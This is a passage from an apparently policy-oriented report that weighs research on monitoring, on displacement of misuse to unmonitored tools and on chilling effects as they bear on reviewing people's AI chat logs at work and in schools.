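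An employee who has found a useful but forbidden way to use AI has good reason to hide it from reviewers. If the employee does, the employer doesn't learn about the method and can't judge whether the rule against it makes sense.

### What the meta-analyses found

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 63 studies of electronic monitoring at work. Its results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

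| Outcome | Independent samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Monitored employees engaged in slightly more counterproductive behaviour, which includes working less than agreed, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues. But monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people in this behaviour, and the results varied widely between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread Siegel and colleagues estimate, monitored employees would misbehave less than unmonitored ones in more than a quarter of settings. The restaurants may well be one of those settings.

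The correlation is weak evidence that monitoring causes misconduct. Only one study of this outcome took place in a laboratory, and most of the field studies in the meta-analysis were not randomised, so the misconduct may have come before the monitoring. Employees or their coworkers reported the behaviour, so the figure could not include a study based on till records. It includes earlier work by Thiel and colleagues, so the meta-analysis doesn't independently confirm their findings.

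Siegel and colleagues also excluded studies of electronic checks on hand-washing in hospitals, because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour. Deterrence should work best for behaviour of that kind, so the average may understate the effect of a narrow check, such as one that looks only for customers' bank details in prompts.

A second meta-analysis, published in 2022 by Daniel Ravid and his colleagues, had similar results. It found no correlation between monitoring and performance, while every type of monitoring tended to increase stress. The analysis covered more than 23,000 people, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. In *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) reviewed research from several fields and also judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral.

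König told Scientific American that workers may briefly improve but then get used to monitoring and return to their routines. He pointed to growing evidence that even police body cameras don't significantly change how officers or the public behave in the long term. But in the restaurants, the effect was still growing in the third month. People may find it harder to ignore a weekly report that a manager can act on than a camera whose footage nobody watches.

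Scientific American also mentions a 2020 study of truck drivers. Those with electronic monitoring were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours, a safety rule that the device could check, but more likely to crash. Similarly, if software searched AI chats for clients' names, employees might learn to delete the names and still paste in the rest of a confidential contract.

### Notice, purpose and intrusiveness

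Employees tend to view monitoring more positively when it is more open and less invasive, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the 2022 analysis. Telling staff what their employer reads also helps deter rule-breaking.

An explanation can affect work as well as attitudes. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) report a randomised trial in an online labour market. They varied which workers were monitored and whether workers were given a reason based on their earlier productivity. On average, surveillance had no significant effect on performance. Workers produced less when nobody explained the decision, even if the decision was to remove the surveillance. Scientific American, describing what appears to be the same trial, reports that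 top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they were allowed to turn off the monitoring software without being told why, but not when they were told they had earned this through good work.

The purpose of monitoring seems to matter for well-being. Equitable Growth (2024), an American research organisation, found that monitoring to protect workers or help them improve was not related to worse health and well-being. Monitoring to discipline workers or discourage them from speaking up was much more strongly related to these outcomes. People in poor health may judge their employer's motives more harshly, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Siegel and colleagues compared some stated purposes and found no clear differences, but they had too few studies to examine monitoring meant to develop employees' skills.

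Employees find intrusive monitoring harder to accept. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) cites an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval (2008) in which monitoring reduced effort once it passed a certain threshold. *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), from the German university FAU, describes a study in which FAU's Wolff and Niessen presented 886 people with workplace scenarios. Participants felt a greater invasion of privacy and more anxiety about evaluation when managers had access to the monitoring data. Denying managers access could ease these concerns, but it would also weaken deterrence because employees would have little to fear from the log.

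Nearly all of this evidence concerns employees' feelings or output. Siegel and colleagues found too few studies to test what makes monitoring increase or reduce misconduct. In an experiment by Thiel and colleagues, monitored participants cheated less if the administrator treated them respectfully and they received the promised cash reward. For log review, fair treatment might include letting employees see and respond to a flag before anyone disciplines them, although these studies did not test that.

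### Human and automated evaluators

Software usually reads AI chats before people do, and employees may respond differently to software than to a human reader. Almog and colleagues studied a related question with 208 American online workers, who wrote captions for 20 photographs. The researchers told 105 participants that ChatGPT would judge the captions and 103 that a person would. Neither group knew about the other. A caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph earned a $1 bonus, so participants had nothing to gain from a more lenient judge.

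People with an AI judge wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against 229 in the other group, and took less time. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group. Pasting is an imperfect sign that someone used an outside tool such as ChatGPT, but answers to a separate question about AI use suggested the same difference. Participants earned $1 if their answer to that question matched the result of AI-detection software.

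The effect on quality is less certain than the difference in pasting, which doesn't depend on adjusting for caption length. At equal length, captions written for the AI judge scored 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations lower, whether people or ChatGPT graded them. Without the adjustment, human graders slightly preferred those captions, giving them 5.07 out of nine against 4.97 for the others, while ChatGPT still preferred the others. The adjustment is questionable because the choice of judge affected length, so captions of equal length may come from different kinds of writer.

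Participants with a human judge said they would feel happier about a high score, which suggests that they cared more about a person's opinion. If the same is true of log review, employees who think only software reads their chats may be less careful than those who expect a human reader. Employers still have a strong financial reason to use software, since ChatGPT graded every caption for $11.67, while the three graduate students cost $6,480 for the same work.

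The experiment did not test rule-breaking, since participants were allowed to paste text. Every participant had a judge, so the experiment can't show how people behave when nobody is checking. The judges saw the finished captions but not the participants' conversations with a chatbot, and the largest penalty they could impose was withholding a dollar. The experiment also had no software to pass suspicious cases to a person, as log review does.

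### From tills to AI conversations

The restaurant study is the best evidence that monitoring can reduce misconduct, but its conditions were unusually favourable. Restaurant Guard reported only thefts so obvious that a waiter could not explain them away. A flagged AI conversation usually needs interpretation, so an employee may expect to talk their way out of real misuse, or worry about getting into trouble for a harmless question. Theft was also frequent enough for managers to respond within weeks, which gave them a chance to show waiters that they were watching. An employer has no such chance with an employee who leaks one important file in five years.

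Waiters could honestly replace the money they lost by giving better service, which brought bigger tips. Employees who can no longer paste confidential files into a chatbot lose the time it saved, unless their employer provides an approved tool that does the same job. They can also switch to a chatbot on their own phones, whereas waiters had to ring up bills on the restaurant's till. Siegel and colleagues note that smartphones have already made monitoring less effective against private internet use at work.

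AI conversations also contain more personal material than most of the records in this research. A till records what a waiter sold and a keystroke counter records how fast somebody typed, but a chat log can show that an experienced accountant didn't understand a basic tax rule, or that an employee asked how to cope with a difficult manager. The small average increase in stress could therefore understate the effect of reading chats. Half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and in one experiment students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes.

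The findings are even harder to apply outside the workplace. For most people, losing a chatbot account is a much smaller penalty than losing a job. Someone who is suicidal or intends to kill a former partner may not weigh the consequences. The deterrence argument applies much better to an employee tempted by a shortcut, or a fraudster who treats bans as a business expense, than to a person in crisis.

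To test directly whether human review reduces rule-breaking, an employer could log AI use in the same way for every team, announce the review to a randomly chosen half, and compare how many confidential files leak from each group. It would have to count leaks without relying on the chat logs, for instance by planting traceable documents, because staff might avoid the logged tool.

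## Whether misuse moves to unmonitored tools

When an employee stops pasting clients' contracts into the company chatbot, the company cannot tell from its chat log whether the employee has quit sharing them with chatbots or now does it on a private phone.

### One log, several explanations

Suppose employees misuse a company's chatbot 100 times a month and reviewers catch 60 of those cases. The company then tells staff that it reads their chats, and the next month reviewers catch only 42. If reviewers still catch 60% of the misuse on the chatbot, employees misused it 70 times that month, 30 fewer than before.

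| | Before the announcement | If 30 stop | If 30 move elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse on the company's chatbot | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Misuse elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Caught | 60 | 42 | 42 |
| Unseen | 40 | 28 | 58 |

The actual outcome is probably between the last two columns. If a share d of the missing 30 cases has moved to unmonitored tools, the number of unseen cases is 28 + 30d. If more than 12 of the 30 have moved (d > 0.4), the company has more undetected misuse than the 40 cases it had before the announcement.

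The calculation assumes that reviewers still catch 60% of misuse, but employees might have learned to word their requests less conspicuously. If employees still misused the company's chatbot 100 times and reviewers caught only 42% of cases, they would again find 42 cases in the log and miss 58.

The company needs data from outside the log to tell these explanations apart. It can survey staff anonymously about private tools before and after the announcement, although some won't admit to using them. Network records show which AI services the company's computers contact, but they don't cover phones on a mobile network. With either method, the company could also mistake the growing popularity of AI for displacement. A staggered introduction, as in the restaurant study, helps with this problem. If the use of outside chatbots rises only in the offices that hear about the review first, general popularity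 is an unlikely explanation. Similar offices with no review can also serve as a comparison.

The company could then estimate d by dividing the rise in outside misuse by the fall in misuse on its own chatbot, after subtracting the changes at the comparison offices from both. A rise of 12 and a fall of 30 would mean that 40% had moved.

### What criminologists have found

Police have a similar problem when burglaries decrease on a street with new cameras. The burglars may have given up, or switched to another street, time of day, method or kind of crime. Criminologists have measured this displacement for decades, often by comparing the protected street with the streets around it and with a similar area further away. They also look for the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in nearby places that have no new protection.

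In 2009 the criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting or cameras to make a particular crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. The 102 evaluations that examined displacement or diffusion contained 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare displacement with the main effect, less crime tended to be displaced than prevented.

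The percentages show how often researchers found signs of displacement, not how much crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" each effect. The Center recommends treating the results as a general guide. Researchers can also miss displacement if, for example, they count burglaries on neighbouring streets but a burglar has switched to credit card fraud.

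A later systematic review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covers 43 quasi-experimental studies of interventions in areas larger than a crime hot spot. It includes a meta-analysis of 20 of them, and it too concludes that displacement is not common.

These reviews are a good reason not to assume that all of the missing misuse has moved. But displacement is probably more common for AI chats than for burglary, because a burglar has to find another area with suitable houses and learn when people are out, while an employee may already have a second chatbot on their phone. Displacement is also harder to measure for AI chats. Burglary victims call the police wherever the burglary happens, but a client seldom learns that somebody pasted their contract into a chatbot.

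Monitoring one tool could also reduce misuse of others. Employees who hear that their company reads its own chatbot's logs may assume it can also see their private accounts on work laptops, and be more careful there. School rules may likewise carry over to the home. In Chalkbeat's *NYC back to school* (2026), a New York mother expects fewer arguments over screen time now that schools are setting limits, because her children are more likely to follow guidance that comes from school. This is only one parent's expectation, and it is about screen time in general.

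### Hidden and unapproved AI use at work

A lot of AI use at work happens outside employer-provided tools. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries that began in November 2024. Among those who used AI for work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, with some using both. More than half (56%) had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and 57% had at some point concealed their use, either by not mentioning it or by presenting AI-generated content as their own. The survey was anonymous, but the true figures may be higher because people tend to underreport behaviour that makes them look bad.

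An employee can hide AI use from a manager without hiding it from a log reviewer. Someone who drafts a report with the company's chatbot and passes it off as their own writing counts towards the 57%, yet the company's log contains the whole conversation. The 70% who use free public tools are a better guide to what reviewers can't see, though some of their employers permit those tools or monitor them in the browser.

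Other surveys come from companies that sell workplace products and services. Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* describes a 2025 survey by the security software company Ivanti. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) covers research for the career platform Resume Now, the identity security firm Okta and the software company PagerDuty. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives another PagerDuty result, and *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports a survey by the office technology company Ricoh.

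| Survey | What workers reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanti | 42% of office workers use generative AI at work, and a third of those keep it secret | Axios |
| Resume Now | 76% have used AI tools they found themselves | Human Resources Director |
| Okta | 52% use AI tools their employer hasn't approved | Human Resources Director |
| PagerDuty | About two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned AI tools | Udinmwen |
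| PagerDuty | 43% have put work correspondence into public AI tools | Human Resources Director |
| Ricoh | Half use unapproved tools every month | Hale |

The results range from about 14% of office workers (a third of Ivanti's 42%) to 76%, largely because the surveys asked about different things. A tool that workers found themselves may be acceptable to an employer who provides none. PagerDuty's two-thirds is hard to reconcile with the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, in which only 6% of employees said their organisation banned generative AI. Employers who allow AI may still ban particular tools, and AI use has grown since early 2025, but the gap is wide enough to treat PagerDuty's figure with caution. Security companies also benefit from making unapproved use look common.

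### Other reasons to hide AI use

None of these figures compares workers whose employer reads their chats with workers whose employer doesn't, so they can't show how much hidden use is a response to log review. Much of it can't be, because many workers have never had a company chatbot to leave. In the Resume Now survey, 52% of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free, publicly available ones.

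Bans are another cause. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 67% of employees whose organisation banned generative AI said they had uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools. The figure was 56% where a policy guided AI use and 33% where there was no policy. According to the study, these figures suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. Harish Peri of Okta told Human Resources Director that bans tend to push AI use further out of view.

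But the percentages seem to cover only employees who use AI, and under a ban those are the people already willing to break a rule. Suppose 60 of 100 employees use AI at a company with no policy, and a third of them, 20 people, upload sensitive files. If a ban cuts the number of users to 15 and two-thirds of them upload files, that is ten people. The number of people leaking files has halved even though the rate among users has doubled. Some companies may also have introduced a ban because their staff were already leaking files.

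Resume Now found that 41% of employees had received no AI tools, training or guidance from their employer. These employees may keep quiet about using AI simply because they don't know how a manager would react.

Stigma gives people a reason to hide even permitted AI use. Axios cites a Duke University study in which people who used generative AI faced negative judgements about their competence and motivation. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Deloitte's finding that many workers are secretive about using AI because they worry managers will think it can do their jobs. Others want to keep an advantage over their colleagues.

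Log review can worsen the effects of stigma. An employee who is embarrassed about relying on AI could use an unmonitored company chatbot without anyone finding out. If a manager can read the log, the employee may prefer a private account, even though they have broken no rule.

Finally, some people prefer another product. Woollacott describes workers who pay for AI tools themselves, as did 18% of AI users in the Melbourne study. An employer can persuade some of them to return by offering a better chatbot, but that won't help an employee who fears being judged.

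### Students' own accounts and devices

Students can also move to tools that their school can't see, as the counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, noticed. Most monitoring vendors don't claim to cover students' own computers or phones. Securly's figures on more than two million AI conversations come from school-issued devices, so they can't show how many students also have a private chatbot account or which questions they ask only there.

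Confusing rules can encourage private use even if nobody reads the logs. High school students had to deal with conflicting rules from their teachers, according to interviews described by the University of Chicago. An English teacher might accept ChatGPT for brainstorming while a maths teacher calls the same thing cheating. A student may find it safer to keep all AI use on a private account than to remember which teacher allows what.

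Phone bans make it harder to switch devices during the school day. New York City schools confiscate internet-connected devices under a state ban. According to ABC7 New York's *Students adjusting to new bell to bell cellphone ban in NYC schools*, some students have found ways to keep their devices, but the teachers' union has not seen widespread use. The ban doesn't apply at home, where students do their homework.

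### The New York and Los Angeles limits

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of AI. New York City paused it for a year for students up to eighth grade, which affects about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of its students (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). High school students may still use AI in limited ways, and tools for students with disabilities or those learning English are exempt. Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for all its students, who number about 378,000. It had previously let students aged 13 and over use AI under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship.

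The limits have not yet produced any evidence about displacement. ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI* (2026) reports that a new coalition in New York will spend the 2026–27 school year evaluating the pause and some pilot programmes. The Los Angeles committee will make its recommendations by the end of the same school year, according to K-12 Dive. For now there are mainly opinions, and LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found that experts and students had mixed views.

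The design of the Los Angeles limit makes it easy for students to move to unmonitored tools. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) explains that Lightspeed filtering software blocks any site or app it classes as an AI tool on the district's Chromebooks, and that tablets have a similar filter. The block also applies when a student signs in to a district profile on a personal device. But students can still use AI for schoolwork on their own devices outside that profile. Tech Brew's *No bots before high school* makes the same point about homework.

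If the filter works, AI use on district devices will fall to almost nothing, whatever students do at home. Lightspeed can record app use on those devices to the second, but its records won't show whether a student has switched to a phone. Some AI use will continue on district devices because Google's search results now include AI-generated summaries. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that Los Angeles has told students not to interact with them.

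Researchers could measure displacement in New York by asking eighth graders, who are subject to the full pause, and ninth graders, who are not, how much they use AI at home. If home use has risen more among the eighth graders since the summer, some of the difference is probably displacement. The comparison would need data from before September or students' recollections of that time.

Even a clear result would be about banning access, which differs from reviewing logs. Students who find ChatGPT blocked have to go elsewhere to use it, whereas those who know that a teacher reads their chats can keep using the school's chatbot for most things and take only private questions elsewhere.

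A ban can be worthwhile even if some use moves to unmonitored tools. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, told Klein that opposing bans because AI is in everything is "a lazy argument", and that restrictions can push companies to remove harmful features. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the two districts had previously blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, then softened their position by the following summer.

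### What a single reviewer can't see

Every reviewer sees only part of a person's AI use. A banned user may open a second account with the same company, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. The company holds both sets of conversations, so its reviewers can judge them together if they discover that both accounts belong to the same person.

If the user moves to a rival service, that company may have its own reviewers, but they won't have the earlier conversations, so each company can see too little to act on. An employer or school usually can't access a private account on either service.

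A model that runs on the user's own computer leaves no log with any AI company. An employer or school might still detect it on a device they manage, but nobody reviews what a person does with it on a private computer. Hiring more reviewers or improving the screening software would not change that.

### When displacement still reduces harm

Moving to an unmonitored tool takes time and effort, and the new tool may not work as well. A model small enough for a home computer is usually less capable than the large ones that AI companies run. A fraudster who has to use a small model may write less convincing messages, and someone acting on impulse may give up before finding another tool.

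The earlier example shows how much less harm misuse must do on the other tool for total harm to fall. Suppose each unseen case does one unit of harm, and the company can undo half the harm of each case it catches. Before the announcement, the 60 caught cases and 40 unseen ones did 70 units of harm. If 30 cases then move to another tool and each does h units of harm there, the total becomes 49 + 30h, which is below 70 only if h is below 0.7. If misuse is equally harmful on the other tool, the total rises to 79, because the company can no longer undo any of the harm from those 30 cases. If it is half as harmful there, the total falls to 64.

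For confidential files, h may be above 1. Axios cites research by the security firm Prompt Security that found 65% of employees who used ChatGPT relied on the free version, where OpenAI can train models on their data. An employee who moves a client's contract from the company's chatbot to a free account has probably made the leak worse. Similarly, a suicidal student who leaves a school chatbot may end up with one that handles the conversation badly and alerts nobody.

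The users who switch to unmonitored tools are likely to be those with the most to hide and the means to switch. Those who stay include careless employees, users who don't know about the review, and people in crisis who aren't thinking about who might read their messages. Log review can still help some of them. Students whose only computer is a school laptop also stay, whether or not they have done anything wrong.

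If real cases move to other tools while harmless use continues, reviewers have almost as much to read but find fewer real cases. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the software produced 10,089 flags, of which 90 were correct. If 30 of the 100 real cases moved elsewhere, it would still produce about 10,060 flags, but only 63 would be correct.

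## Whether monitoring discourages legitimate questions

Users with nothing to hide may also change what they ask once they know somebody can read it. Critics of surveillance have argued this for decades, but American courts have often rejected the argument for lack of proof. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) recounts two such decisions by the US Supreme Court. In 1972 the Court refused to treat a "subjective 'chill'" as a substitute for a specific harm, and in 2013 it called similar fears "too speculative".

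### What would count as a chilling effect

A testable version of the claim is that lawful use of a service falls, or its content changes, because people believe somebody is watching. A later paper by Penney, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, uses a similar definition for laws and state surveillance, and acknowledges "significant gaps" in the evidence. The main difficulty is that nobody records the questions users decide not to type, so researchers have to estimate what people would have asked if they had not felt watched.

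People hold back for different reasons. A student writing about terrorism might avoid asking how a car bomb works for fear of being punished, for example by the police. An accountant might avoid asking about a basic tax rule for fear of embarrassment. Someone else might leave the name of their illness out of a prompt because databases leak. That precaution is reasonable even for a user who trusts the reviewers, and the user loses little if the chatbot can still give a useful answer.

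Each motive needs a different remedy. Clear rules about when a company calls the police might reassure the student but would not help the accountant. Faster deletion would help the person who worries about leaks.

People who avoid asking a question on a monitored service may still ask it on another. To measure how many legitimate questions go unanswered because of monitoring, a researcher would have to know whether those people found an answer anywhere.

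### Wikipedia after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from large internet companies. Millions of people learned about the surveillance at roughly the same time, for reasons unrelated to what they wanted to read, so researchers could compare their behaviour before and after.

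Penney counted monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles that matched the terrorism keywords on a list the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Some keywords were alarming, such as "dirty bomb", and others were ordinary, such as "Nigeria". Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, with 2.07 for Nigeria and 3.46 for improvised explosive devices.

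Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, or about 19%. A simple average ignores any trend that was already under way, so Penney also fitted a model that separates a sudden drop from a change in direction:

views in month t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂(after June 2013) + β₃(months since June 2013) + error

β₁ is the monthly trend before the revelations, β₂ is the sudden change and β₃ is the change in the trend. Penney left out the article on Hamas because its views had risen sharply during two conflicts in Gaza. Views of the other 47 articles dropped suddenly by just under 25%. They had been growing by about 41,000 a month and then fell by about 26,000 a month.

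Penney then compared the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns with articles that should have worried readers less.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Monthly trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | −26% | Reversed, from growth to decline |
| 23 on domestic security, mostly government agencies | −19% | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2%, not significant | No significant change |
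| 26 of the most popular | About −7%, not significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | No significant change |

The sudden drop is weaker evidence than it looks. Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views that month, which leaves about 11 percentage points specific to the terrorism articles. Those articles fell only about seven points more than the articles on domestic security. Penney calls the fall in the security articles insignificant, but the reported p-value is 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. The fall loses significance only after correcting for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the previous month's.

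The reversed trend is harder to explain by general traffic, since none of the comparison groups shows a reversal. News may explain part of it. The terrorism articles had been gaining readers quickly, and the Boston Marathon bombing happened in April 2013. If the attack sent people to these articles, some of the later decline could be fading interest.

The data also count page views rather than people, and Penney could not tell which country readers came from or whether they found the same information elsewhere. The study is therefore evidence for a chilling effect on reading about sensitive topics, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

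### Searches that could cause trouble or embarrassment

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) studied the same event using Google's public data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. According to Vice, nearly 6,000 people rated whether the terms would get them into trouble or embarrass them, for example with their family or the US government. These ratings help to separate fear of punishment from fear of embarrassment.

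American searches for terms likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 5% after the revelations about NSA surveillance, as Tucker explains in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Vice reports that searches for less sensitive terms appeared to rise, so a general decline in searching probably doesn't explain the fall. The 5% average could mean that everyone searched slightly less for these terms or that one person in 20 stopped altogether.

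Americans did not search less for personally sensitive terms such as "gender reassignment", according to Priceonomics. This fits fear of the government better than fear of embarrassment. But users in America's ten largest trading partners searched less for both kinds of term, including "eating disorder". Surveillance aimed at security threats may therefore discourage questions about health. If reviewing chat logs has the same effect, a school that looks only for violence could still discourage students from asking about an illness.

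The NSA was also a distant observer. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 chapter by Marthews and Tucker, explains that mass digital surveillance signals less interest in a particular person than being watched by a police officer does. A teacher or manager who reads chats knows the writer and can affect their grades or career, so the effect could be larger than in the Google study. Reviewers at an AI company are more distant, like the NSA.

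### Whether the effect lasts

Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found little lasting change in how Americans protected their privacy. It used records from Bing and other sources, covering May 2013 to January 2014. In the week after the first Snowden reports, the share of Bing users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. When Prince George was born in July 2013, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 percentage points in a day.

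Use of Tor, a system that hides which websites a person visits, rose by up to 10%, or about 15,000 users, but only in the third to fifth weeks. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4% in the first week and then fell below their earlier level, although the media kept reporting on surveillance.

These results don't contradict Penney's, because Preibusch measured how many people sought privacy and Penney measured how many avoided a subject. Skipping an article takes no effort, while using Tor takes some technical knowledge, so uneasy readers may have given up on a topic without looking for a safer way to read about it. But Preibusch's findings also fit a simpler explanation, that most people were not very worried.

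Counting page views or searches could miss changes in what people say. Penney described chilling effects as "a force for conformity" in the Wikipedia study, and later developed the idea in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022). On this account, people who feel watched move towards what they think others expect of them, and silence is only one way to do so. A student might write just as many messages to a school chatbot but express opinions closer to the teacher's. Researchers would have to compare the content of the messages to detect this. Clearer rules about punishment might not help much, because people can conform without fearing any particular penalty.

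### What people say about their own caution

A 2015 Pew Research Center survey asked Americans whether surveillance had changed their behaviour. Of those who knew about the Snowden stories, about a third said they had changed their internet or phone habits, and 13% said they avoided certain terms online. These figures come from a summary in Strategic Study India (2016), a blog that appears to have reposted a news article.

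The Center for Democracy and Technology has asked American students whether monitoring makes them hide their true thoughts online, and whether it makes them more careful about what they search for. A yes to the second question isn't enough to tell whether the student has lost anything. The student may have stopped reading about depression, which is a loss, or may only have stopped looking up videos of fights.

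Self-reported caution is weaker evidence than observed behaviour for other reasons too. People can say they are careful when they aren't, and they often don't know why they changed a habit. Penney quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove's warning that, if we accept such statements at face value, anyone can prove they were chilled by saying so. Surveys can also understate the effect, because students who distrust their school's monitoring may not answer honestly if the school hands out the survey.

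Students do distinguish between kinds of monitoring. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 students at three Chinese secondary schools about AI tutors that notice when someone is stuck. Most students (61.3%) found such help acceptable, and 8.2% did not. But their willingness to share data depended on what the tutor would record:

| What the AI tutor could use | Students willing |
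|---|---|
| Steps in solving a problem | 74.5% |
| Frequent types of mistake | 73.0% |
| How long they had been stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they were paying attention | 34.8% |

The students seem to mind records of their work less than records of personal information. A chat log can contain both, such as when a student asking for help with algebra mentions that they didn't sleep because their parents were fighting. The survey did not ask about human reviewers, so students who are willing to share their algebra with software may not be willing to let a teacher read the whole conversation.

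### An experiment with visible AI use

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested what happens when an employer can see how much workers rely on AI. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers on the online labour market Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bears and trucks. Workers chose a category for each image, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their answer if the two differed. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time, which was better than any of them managed alone.

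The job paid $10. Almog promised to invite 30% of the workers back at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. A random third of the workers knew that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. The others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Half of this second group also learned that Almog had assured the specialist of their good record on Upwork.

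All the workers knew that the specialist's instructions were to judge only how accurately they would do the same task again, with the same AI help. A worker who trusted those instructions had no reason to use the AI less. They did so anyway:

| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
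| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% (difference not significant) |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The assurance about workers' records made no measurable difference, so the right-hand column combines everyone whose AI use was visible. These workers spent about two seconds longer on each first answer without becoming significantly more accurate. They also did not get better at choosing which advice to reject. Almog simulated what would have happened if workers with hidden AI use had randomly rejected 14% of the advice they accepted. In the simulation, their gain from using the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3-point gain among workers whose AI use was visible.

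Almog explains the result with a simple model. Workers who care only about accuracy should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer, p, is at or below the AI's accuracy, κ. If they expect the evaluator to mark them down for relying on AI, the threshold is lower:

switch if p ≤ κ − λ

Here λ is the expected penalty for relying on AI, measured in accuracy. To find out how workers would judge AI use, Almog asked some workers who returned for the second job to score 20 profiles of other workers. They could earn more by giving high scores to people who then did well. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by one point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36 points.

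If workers expected a penalty of that size, λ would be 0.36. When the AI's answer was 85% likely to be right (κ = 0.85), they would then do best to keep any answer of their own that they thought was more than 49% likely to be right. These judges had all worked with their own AI use visible, which may have taught them to see heavy use as a bad sign.

Almog also tested what the workers feared. After the task, they could choose one sentence to appear in the public feedback on their Upwork profile. The sentence would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Almog told those whose AI use was visible that the feedback would also reveal whether they had relied on AI more than average. In this group, 25.8% chose the sentence about confidence, compared with 11.9% of the other workers. Almog concludes that the workers whose AI use was visible feared looking unsure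 of their own judgement.

That conclusion is plausible, but the instructions may have influenced the choice. They reminded these workers that heavy AI use might concern future employers and suggested that the right sentence could help. A later questionnaire supports Almog's interpretation. Workers who returned for it rated confidence as the least important quality to show employers in general, but the most important for work that involves AI.

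The workers stood to lose a better-paid contract, so the experiment mainly measures their fear of hurting their careers. In a companion study with the same task, Almog removed the financial consequences of other people's opinions, but participants still used the AI less. Embarrassment alone can therefore discourage people from using a helpful tool.

The evaluator in the main experiment saw only a percentage, and the workers never typed a question. Log review reveals far more, including what an employee didn't know and how they asked about it, so it could discourage use more strongly. But reviewers usually look for broken rules rather than signs of incompetence, and they never read most chats. The experiment suggests that hiding the text may not be enough, because a dashboard that shows only how much each employee uses AI could also discourage use.

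### What people tell chatbots anyway

Many people confide in chatbots, partly because they misunderstand who protects their data. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) draws on 21 interviews with American adults who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Participants wrongly believed that laws such as HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protected these chats as they would a conversation with a licensed therapist. They also saw less risk in revealing their feelings than in revealing their finances or location.

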